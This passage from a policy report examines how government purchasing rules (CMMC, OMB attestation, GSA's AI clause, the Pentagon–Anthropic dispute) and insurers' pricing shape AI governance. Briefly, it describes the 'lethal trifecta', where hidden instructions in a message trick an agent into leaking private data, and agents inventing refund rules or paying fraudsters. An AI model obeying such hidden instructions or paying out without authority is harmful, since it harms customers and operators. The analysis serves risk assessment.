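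On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended outside certification of contractors, four months before it was due to begin. Officials justified the suspension in the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) by saying that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The suspension memo also cited a severe shortage of assessors, as SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* reports. Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) reports that there were only around 100 in May, when experts thought the department needed thousands. If each assessed two contractors a month, they could certify about 7,200 in three years, which is how long a certificate lasts, but the department had expected tens of thousands of contractors to need one. The DoD Inspector General (2025) also found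 that nobody was verifying that the accreditation body authorised only qualified assessors, so the department could not be sure that the ones it had were competent.

The cost figures only partly support the suspension. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, removing the outside check saves about a third of the cost. The rest goes on meeting and documenting requirements that still apply. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a contractor on one day. That criticism of certificates is fair, but it applies at least as much to self-assessments.

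The department still carries out some assessments itself, and the False Claims Act applies to false statements. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, paid $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet security requirements and submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not need to allege a data breach. But the alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024, and a lawsuit can punish a contractor years after it submits false evidence. An outside assessor might have found the missing security plans before the department paid.

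### How long purchasing rules last

The US government's requirement for secure software was even cheaper to satisfy than CMMC, but it did not last. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. A standard form followed in March 2024. OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said the policy had kept agencies from tailoring their requirements and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still check suppliers' security according to the risk, and they can keep using the form.

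Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the statement especially burdensome, and that its main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. He argues that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and produce the evidence in the course of its work. If so, the requirement put most pressure on less careful suppliers, who gained most when OMB withdrew it.

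The Biden administration had planned to make the software requirement more formal by writing it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, but the Trump administration dropped that plan before it withdrew the memoranda, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). CMMC had gone through formal rulemaking and fared little better. The department halted outside certification with a memo and then, on September 3, used a class deviation to order contracting officers to remove it from existing and new contracts. GSA's clause for language models is itself a class deviation, so a later administration could probably withdraw it just as easily.

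Suppliers have less reason to invest in meeting a rule if they expect the government to withdraw it. Suppose assurance costs the refund company £60,000 up front and brings in £25,000 of extra profit for each year that the rule is in force. If there is a 25% chance at the end of each year that the government withdraws the rule, the rule will last four years on average and bring in £100,000. If the chance is 50%, the rule will last two years on average and bring in £50,000, which is less than the assurance costs, so the company would do better to wait.

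Suppliers that have already invested in compliance may continue with it after the rule stops applying. *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, published by MeriTalk, reports that most respondents to a survey after the CMMC suspension were still working towards certification or already had it. The survey was run by Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC assessments. Some respondents may expect outside certification to return. A main contractor can also keep requiring certificates from its suppliers after the government stops.

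### A contract clause against refusals

A buyer can use its purchasing power for any purpose, including to override a supplier's safeguards. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 6, 2026), already included many of the final clause's provisions for useful evidence, such as summaries of an agent's steps and the right to run government tests. But it also said that an AI system must not refuse to produce outputs because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", and it let the government use the system for any lawful purpose. If a developer's policy stopped its model from compiling profiles of people from their social media posts, an agency could still have demanded those profiles wherever the law allowed them.

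GSA specified that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The ban would therefore have applied mainly to filters, instructions and usage rules, which a supplier can change for one customer. Under the draft's seven-day notice of weaker safeguards, an agency could have learned that some guardrails had become weaker while prohibiting others because they led to refusals. The draft made contractors liable for decommissioning costs if they broke its rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, but not if safety evidence was missing.

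GSA postponed the clause after industry objected and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA's June 17 redraft covered only language models that process government data. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, attributes the revisions to industry's concerns about scope and feasibility. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for contractors, including an exemption for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix a fault before termination. The ban on refusals had been part of the government's licence to use the system, and the redraft narrowed that licence. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed this change and a move towards screening foreign ownership by risk instead of banning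 foreign AI outright, as the March draft had.

The June redraft still required its duties to flow down the whole supply chain, even to developers that might have no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC objected that this was unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models for anyone to download and may never learn that a contractor is using one. The final clause in September narrowed the flow-down, and the ban on refusals is not among its reported terms. PSC's objections mostly concerned intellectual property, cost and feasibility, so the changes do not show that GSA decided to protect developers' safeguards.

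### The Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA published its March draft a week after the government broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, two uses it considered unsafe. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that private vendors should not dictate how it conducts operations once it acquires a technology. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Military contractors faced having to cut commercial ties with it.

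Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk in two courts, under different laws, and the rulings conflict. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for the company. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, and that the company's good intentions did not affect whether it was a supply-chain risk, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon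 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor as a supply-chain risk for enforcing restrictions honestly and openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit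 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in knowing that a model will work when soldiers depend on it, and elected governments have a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. But a supplier that loses sales because it keeps a safeguard has a reason to remove it, and other suppliers will notice. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if the department can blacklist it for any safeguard the department dislikes. In the decision rule, S rewards whatever the buyer wants, and here the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. The dispute also suggests that government is not always a big enough customer to impose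 its terms, since Anthropic gave up the contract rather than accept them.

### Expertise, waivers and dependence on a few suppliers

Officials may not understand what they are buying. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have corrected. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after delivery, but the judge found that it had none in national security systems. An independent assurer with access to the system could investigate whether a developer can alter a model after delivery. A small transport authority could pay an assurer to run the fraud tests, or share a technical team with other authorities, but it would still need someone who knows enough to choose the right tests. A buyer should also let the supplier respond to adverse findings before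 imposing a penalty.

Waivers can weaken a requirement, because a supplier has no reason to produce the evidence if the waiver has no deadline. Under the software rule, an agency whose supplier could not sign the statement could ask OMB for an extension and keep using the product, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards it requires for a particular high-impact system. Some flexibility is sensible, because cutting off a system that people rely on may do more harm than a missing document. CMMC's rules allow flexibility but set a deadline. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 can receive a conditional status while it fixes certain minor gaps, but loses that status if it has not fixed them within 180 days.

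Buyers that depend on a few suppliers have trouble refusing any of them. Days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government later discussed using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work. Judge Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, but it also shows how hard it is to do without a leading supplier. Buyers can deduct payments instead of terminating contracts, and they can also make switching easier. Despite its faults, GSA's March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data and past conversations in open formats, so that an agency could move them to a competitor's system.

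### Small firms and companies that never sell to government

Evidence costs a small supplier more relative to its income, so requiring it could leave buyers with fewer suppliers. A £30,000 audit is 6% of the £500,000 refund contract but 60% of a £50,000 one. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, Lyndon Lattie of the five-person company SmartCert said it had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, to prepare for a CMMC assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing company, told the hearing that specialist subcontractors might drop out because they could not meet the security requirements.

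Small firms proposed ways to reduce the burden other than lowering standards. Lattie wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need to protect it, and the department's own review reached a similar conclusion. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces that many suppliers could share. For AI, a buyer could ask for full evidence only when a system can pay out money or make decisions about people. It could also pay for tests of a widely used model once instead of making every small reseller repeat them, though each reseller would still need to test its own finished agent.

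None of these remedies affects a company that does not want government business. A developer that sells a refund agent only to online shops loses nothing when a transport authority demands an audit report. A supplier that does sell to government can stop if compliance costs more than the profit on those sales. In the California study, private firms sometimes adopted a standard that only public buyers required, but they did so where certification could raise rents and local architects had learned how to meet the standard. An online shop may see no comparable benefit in an audited refund agent.

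## How insurers turn governance into a price

An online shop that never sells to government may still want insurance against its refund agent's mistakes, so insurers can influence some operators that public buyers cannot. Insurers also have a financial reason to ask for evidence, because they pay if the agent is worse than it looked. An underwriter decides whether to offer cover and on what terms.

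### Four ways to influence an operator

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that businesses often need insurance to trade, so insurers can keep careless firms out of a market by refusing to cover those that don't meet minimum safety standards. Insurers can also withhold only part of their cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that they offer full cover only to clients with a sound system for managing AI risk.

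Underwriters can also charge a well-governed operator less than a poorly governed operator of the same kind. This difference in price is the premium differential. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for excellent security in cyber insurance, and differentials of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance, where the price depends on engineers' safety reports. An insurer can achieve a similar effect by keeping the premium the same and covering less. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, an analysis by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests that operators who don't monitor their AI may have to bear more of each loss themselves or accept lower coverage limits.

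Some policies pay only if the operator has kept up certain controls. Suppose the refund company's policy requires it to rerun its fraud tests after every model update. If it stops testing and the agent then pays a ring of fraudsters, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim. Trout and colleagues write that a lapsed or misrepresented certificate can already lead to a dispute over cover in cyber insurance, and they expect AI certificates to work the same way. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logs and unanswered alerts. The company notices such a condition only if it reads the policy or suffers a loss, so the condition is a weaker daily incentive than a higher premium. It can also hurt passengers, who may go unpaid if the insurer refuses the claim and the company has no money.

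Finally, an insurer can help prevent the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest auditing each client twice, with time in between to fix what the first audit found. The start-up Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every AI agent that a client runs, blocking bad actions before they happen, and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Some insurers will not want to monitor their clients this closely. Joerg Proeve, a former cyber insurance executive, explains in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an insurer can face a claim itself if it discovers a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it.

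### Adverse selection

Suppose 100 companies run similar refund agents. Half are careful, with expected losses of $30,000 a year each, and half are careless, with expected losses of $90,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart expects to pay out $60,000 per company, so it charges everyone $75,000 to keep 20% of the premium as its margin. A careful company might pay $50,000 for coverage, but not $75,000, so the careful companies leave. The insurer now collects $75,000 from each remaining company and pays out $90,000 on average.

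This is adverse selection, in which an insurer's price attracts bad risks and drives away good ones. Raising the premium to $112,500 would restore the margin but would not bring back the careful companies. Evidence that identified those companies would bring them back, because the insurer could then offer them cover for $37,500 and still keep its 20% margin.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is high for AI agents because operators know much more about their systems than insurers do, and similar systems can carry very different risks. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards. An insurer that set premiums by capability would have charged these developers about the same.

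Adverse selection depends on operators knowing how risky they are, and many don't know what can go wrong with AI. A careless company that thinks it is careful is no more eager to buy insurance than anyone else. In that case the insurer needs evidence mainly to avoid setting the wrong price.

Once careful companies start submitting test results to get a discount, an underwriter can reasonably suspect those that submit none. But a company may have other reasons to withhold results. Proeve writes that policyholders worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. An insurer would get more evidence if it promised in the policy not to do this, though it would then lose some of its power to refuse claims.

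### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose the refund company wants to insure its American business, where the agent handles 5 million conversations a year. The figures below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Where an underwriter can get it | Example |
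|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of an incident | Past incidents, including similar mistakes by people; deliberate attempts to break the system (red teaming) | $400,000 |
| Probability | Incidents per unit of use | Tests in realistic conditions, until there are enough claims | 0.02 per million conversations |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Usage records, or revenue as a rough substitute | 5 million conversations |
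| System | Adjustment for design, safeguards and governance | Audits, certificates, technical documents | 1 |
| Sector | Adjustment for where the agent works | The operator's business | 1.5 |
| Accumulation | Extra charge for correlated loss | Models of what could fail for many clients at once | 1.2 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps | The insurer's own target | 20% |

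The company can expect 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years, at an average cost of $40,000 a year. The three adjustments raise this to $40,000 × 1 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $72,000. Dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $90,000. The formula has no separate term for brokers' commission or the insurer's staff, so the margin has to cover these too.

Probability is the hardest term to estimate. Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of the claims history that insurers lack, because tests cover the operator's current system and can reveal differences between two agents built on the same model. But tests are much better at measuring common errors than rare disasters. An underwriter would need about 150 million incident-free test conversations to be 95% confident, from testing alone, that the incident rate is no higher than 0.02 per million.

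An underwriter would have to work in two steps. Tests might show that the agent invents a refund rule in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, or 500 times a year. The underwriter must then judge how many of those errors will lead to a $400,000 incident. A rate of 0.1 incidents a year implies that 1 error in 5,000 does. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the premium should be $450,000 instead of $90,000, and testing would not reveal the mistake because only claims can show how often errors lead to incidents.

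Severity is easier to estimate because insurers already know what many of the same mistakes cost when people make them. Red teaming helps estimate the worst case. If testers cannot get the refund agent to pay more than £200 at a time, very large losses from a single conversation are less likely. To measure exposure, Trout and colleagues prefer records of actual use to the usual proxies of revenue and company size, so that a firm with one internal chatbot doesn't subsidise a firm with many AI customer service agents.

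Governance affects the price most directly through the system factor, where it is easy to count twice. If testers examined the agent with its safeguards on, the probability term already reflects them, so a separate discount for having them would credit the company twice. The factor should mostly reflect what tests cannot show, such as whether staff will retest the agent after the next update.

It should also reflect how the operator has configured the agent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent's combined ability to see private data, read content from strangers and communicate with the outside world. A stranger can trick such an agent into giving the data away by hiding instructions in a message. The refund agent has all three abilities because it sees bookings, reads passengers'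 messages and replies to them. Leung and colleagues found that current AI insurance policies do not appear to price this risk directly.

The refund company can do little about the accumulation factor. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model update could produce claims from many of an insurer's clients in the same week. Good governance at the company does not make that update less likely, although it may help its staff catch the fault sooner.

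### When refusal matters more than price

A 25% discount on the $90,000 premium saves the company $22,500 a year. If the control that earns the discount costs $60,000 a year, the discount alone does not justify buying it. Even a 40% discount, as in nuclear insurance, would save only $36,000. To break even, the company would need a two-thirds discount, or a 25% discount on a $240,000 premium. If the $60,000 were a one-off cost, however, the 25% discount on the current premium would recover it in just under three years. Discounts of this size are therefore more likely to pay for a one-off purchase, such as a logging system, than for a recurring expense, such as extra staff.

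The insurer may be right not to offer more. With the sector adjustment, the company's expected losses are $60,000 a year, so a control that prevents a quarter of them saves $15,000 but costs four times as much. The control may also protect customers who never claim, but insurers have no reason to give a discount for that.

Refusal to insure works differently because it threatens the company's sales. Suppose a contract with a chain of shops earns the company $200,000 a year in profit, before insurance and the cost of the control, and requires it to carry AI liability insurance. If every insurer insists on the control, the company can pay $60,000 for it and $67,500 for the discounted premium, and keep $72,500. Without the control, it can't get insurance and loses the contract. Refusal gives the company a financial reason to adopt the control whenever the profit that depends on being insured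 is more than $127,500, the combined cost of the control and the premium.

If no customer requires insurance, an insurer's threat to refuse coverage may not sway a company. The company saves $90,000 in premium and takes on expected losses of $60,000, so on average it is $30,000 better off. A small company has more reason to do what the insurer asks, because it may not survive a $400,000 incident that a large company could easily absorb.

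Refusing cover also fails if the company can get it elsewhere without adopting the control. The company may already have cover, because policies that don't mention AI account for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover, according to an estimate by the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, should demand minimum standards so that underwriters cannot compete by dropping them.

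For some risks, refusing cover makes more sense than charging extra. Leung and colleagues argue that underwriters should treat the lethal trifecta as a reason to decline cover or set conditions before they try to price it, because the operator can remove the danger by taking away one of the agent's three abilities. The refund company could, for example, let the agent send only a few fixed replies. With a surcharge, the company could keep the dangerous design by paying a higher premium.

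### What an underwriter can use as evidence

Property insurers have long used detailed evidence of this kind to set premiums. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies US insurers with standard forms and ratings, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, based on a 1915 schedule, gives points for emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to rate how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Property owners in communities with better scores pay lower premiums, so a town can see what it would gain from improving its water supply.

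Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents, based on how current the agent's safeguards are, how well the operator monitors it, how it performed under stress and how well the organisation manages it. They say the fire and building schedules work, and cite a finding that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. That finding supports the codes more than the scoring. AI would also be harder to score than a town, because a refund agent can behave differently the day after an update, while a fire department changes slowly.

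Nobody has built such a schedule for AI agents, so underwriters have to choose among several kinds of evidence. The table relies largely on Trout and colleagues' comparison of four standards and frameworks. They have an interest in the result, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) employs their lead author and maintains AIUC-1, one of the four. They disclose this and say that the co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on the merits of AIUC-1.

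| Evidence | What an underwriter learns | Paper maturity or measured performance | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the operator says about its controls | Maturity, in the operator's own words | Usually updated once a year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The operator has a management system for AI and tests for reliability, with no set pass mark | Maturity | Standard changes every few years |
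| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The operator says it follows voluntary US government guidance; there is no certificate | Maturity | Framework changes every few years |
| STAR for AI certificate | The operator has detailed controls, mainly for cybersecurity, and tests for reliability, with no set pass mark | Mostly maturity | No known schedule for revisions |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The operator has detailed controls, and its agent reached set scores in tests | Both | Quarterly tests and revisions |
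| Repeated technical tests | How often this agent fails in simulated use, and how badly under attack | Performance | As recent as the last test |
| Usage data | How much the agent does, which model it uses, how often its safeguards step in | Performance and exposure | Potentially continuous |

The differences are clearer for a particular failure, such as an agent that invents a refund rule. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention made-up answers and only requires the company to define how it checks its system. NIST's guidance names the problem and recommends safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI covers it through a general rule on checking outputs. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and the agent must pass third-party tests. Judging by the standards' contents, AIUC-1 is therefore more useful for pricing a refund agent,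 but Trout and colleagues did not compare how many losses certified operators had.

Trout and colleagues expect US courts to look to NIST's framework, rather than ISO/IEC 42001, when deciding what counts as reasonable care, because courts have preferred free government guidance in cybersecurity cases. A company that follows NIST's framework may therefore cost its insurer less to defend, even if its AI agent makes as many mistakes as before.

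Questionnaires are the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest to get wrong. Cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). According to Proeve, applicants said yes, but half the time they had not set it up properly. For AI, an underwriter could ask whether a refund agent has safeguards against manipulation, and nearly every company could truthfully say yes. It would be more useful to ask how many of 1,000 attempts to manipulate the agent succeeded.

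Even good test results are a limited basis for pricing. Global Reinsurance reports that the broker Gallagher Re has warned current AI model evaluations are not fit for underwriting, because most score what a model can do on fixed tasks and don't fully capture how it behaves in messier conditions. Tests of the operator's own agent are better than general benchmarks, but they also go out of date.

Usage data could fill some of the gaps between tests. The model's developer can often see which version an operator runs, whether content filters are on and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. Insurers would need the operator's permission and the developer's cooperation to get this data. Cowbell, a US insurer, has introduced connectors that collect such data from clients' AI systems.

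Performance should count for more than maturity in setting today's price, because it is closer to the losses the insurer will pay for. An excellent management system cannot make up for an agent that fails its tests. Maturity is more useful for judging whether today's performance will last until the policy ends. Suppose two companies' refund agents make equally few mistakes in January, but only one company retests its agent after each update. The underwriter should expect the other company's results to go out of date sooner.

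### AI policies on sale in 2026

Leung and colleagues listed 14 products and endorsements (additions to an existing policy) that explicitly cover AI losses. The list is based on insurers' public statements, and the contracts may cover less. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, stand-alone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Proeve's account of the market shows that sellers assess customers in quite different ways.

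| Policy | On sale since | What the insurer mainly assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | How the operator built and maintains the model, and its past performance |
| Armilla AI liability | April 2025 | The AI system, informed by Armilla's more than 500 earlier evaluations |
| AIUC | July 2025 | AIUC-1 certification, including thousands of simulated attacks |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Risk estimates based on past AI lawsuits |
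| Ordinary technology liability policies with an AI endorsement (Vouch, Hartford, Hiscox) | Established product | Revenue, headcount, line of business and past claims |

Munich Re is the clearest example of an insurer that bases its price on measured performance. Its aiSure policies can back a promise that a model will stay above an agreed level of accuracy, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses. Tests can measure such losses well, but this pricing method may not work for an incident that happens once in ten years.

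Armilla and AIUC also test AI systems, but both sell insurance too. Armilla raised its policy limit to $25 million in January (Armilla AI, 2026). Proeve objects that the data are not independent when the evaluator is also the insurer, but an insurer that passes bad agents will lose money on them. That argument is weaker for AIUC because another insurer, Beazley, backs the policies it sells. How much AIUC loses from a lenient test depends on how the two share the losses.

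At the other end of the market, a technology company can add AI cover to an ordinary liability policy without any assessment of its AI. Proeve says insurers price these policies the same way as policies for payroll software. The buyer therefore saves nothing through good governance, so P in the decision rule is zero.

Small firms are getting more choice of AI liability insurance. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes cover that HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched in March for lawsuits that result from a firm's use of AI. Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized firms in November, but it does not become available until January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports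 that the policy can cover an agent that makes payments without the required approval, as the refund agent might. Because the policy is meant to pay when controls fail, Cowbell has a strong reason to examine a firm's controls before selling it one.

Cowbell will use three ratings alongside its other information about a client. The first covers whether the client knows what its AI systems are doing, and the second covers how reliable those systems are and how much they can do on their own. The third, for governance, covers documents, access controls, red-team tests and alignment with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Cowbell says strong governance reduces uncertainty about a client, but it has not said how much a better rating lowers the premium.

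### No evidence yet that maturity predicts losses

No published tariff or loss data show that governance maturity predicts AI losses. techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) says that organisations with robust governance pay lower premiums, but gives no prices and acknowledges that underwriters have no claims history to work from. Proeve has not seen a public demonstration of how an insurer converts a test result into expected losses and then into a price.

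Existing loss figures do not separate well-governed operators from the rest. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said that clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. AIUC's analysis of public data, which Trout and colleagues present with many caveats, suggests that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

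The gap is unsurprising because serious incidents are rare and the market is small. Suppose poorly governed companies each have 0.1 incidents a year, as in the pricing example, and well-governed ones have 25% fewer. An insurer would need about 2,200 company-years of records for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 clients in each group, that would take 11 years, and the agents would have changed many times by then. Until insurers have enough data, underwriters have to rely on judgement when they set a discount for maturity. Insurers could collect the data sooner by pooling their records, as Trout and colleagues recommend, provided they also agreed on how to measure governance.

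## Whether insurance pricing makes operators safer

Insurance can make an operator less careful because someone else pays for the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the refund company can buy a filter that stops its agent from inventing refund rules. The filter costs $5,000 a year and cuts the company's expected losses of $60,000 by a quarter, or $15,000. Without insurance, the company has a good reason to buy it. With full cover at a fixed premium, the insurer keeps the $15,000 saving, so the company doesn't buy it.

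An insurer can limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The company expects 0.15 incidents a year at $400,000 each, and the filter would prevent a quarter of them, or 0.0375 a year. The deductible would have to be about $133,000 per incident before the filter was worth buying. The insurer can also charge less to companies that have the filter, if it can check that they do. But these measures may only make the company as careful as it would be without insurance. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether insurers can make companies more careful than that.

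### Insurers as private regulators

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of their 2012 law review article, that private insurers can often outperform government at regulating risky behaviour. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency doesn't. A policyholder knows which precautions it has taken, but an insurer that has handled thousands of claims may know better how well each one works. The insurer can also charge less to firms that adopt a safeguard instead of requiring everyone to buy it, so that firms for which it is cheap will choose it.

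They also argue that insurers encourage precautions that benefit other people. A hidden tracking device deters thieves from stealing any car, because they can't tell which cars have one. The owner who pays for the device ignores the benefit to other owners, but an insurer that covers many of them gains from it, and insurers often give a 20% discount for installing one. They cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own injury record, especially at large firms.

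Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are the leading sceptics. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but argue that deductibles, inspections and policy conditions mostly limit the extra losses that insurance causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the failures they document: insurers have underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

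Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, tries to work out when each side is right. If an operator were rational and well informed, and could pay for all the harm it caused, insurance could not improve its behaviour. Insurers can help only if something makes the operator too careless, such as overconfidence, a race with competitors, or the expectation of a government bailout. Trout finds the most room for improvement in rare, large accidents that harm outsiders. There is less room when the victims are customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. The refund agent falls in between, since a transport authority can replace it but a passenger cannot.

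### Measuring risk and insisting on safety

The two sides disagree about whether insurers can measure risk well enough to reward care. For AI, the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Most answers in the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey of 144 people in the London insurance market rested on opinion rather than data, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, Trout and colleagues report, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have picked better clients than average, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

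How much insurers gain from safety is also unclear. Once a client has paid its premium, every loss it avoids is profit for the insurer, but competition pushes the premium down at renewal. An insurer that keeps 20% of the premium after claims earns $15,000 on a client with expected losses of $60,000, but only $11,250 if those losses fall to $45,000. Ben-Shahar and Logue reply that lower prices attract more customers, but in this example the insurer would need a third more clients to earn as much as before. An insurer can also reduce what it pays without preventing any harm, for example by contesting claims or hiring lawyers who restrict what clients write down about an incident.

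Competition between insurers can work for or against safety. Suppose an insurer requires the $5,000 filter and takes 25% off the refund company's $90,000 premium. The company now pays $72,500 for both, so it is $17,500 better off, and the insurer wins its business. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to work this way. But if a rival offers cover for $70,000 without asking about safeguards, the company saves another $2,500 by switching and dropping the filter. The rival still collects more than the $60,000 it expects to pay out, so it may not regret the offer until a year of unusually high claims.

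Insurers call a period of plentiful, cheap cover a soft market, and one of scarce, expensive cover a hard market. The sceptics' argument is strongest in a soft market, when an insurer that makes demands can easily lose the client.

### Anaesthesia, nuclear power, cars and cybersecurity

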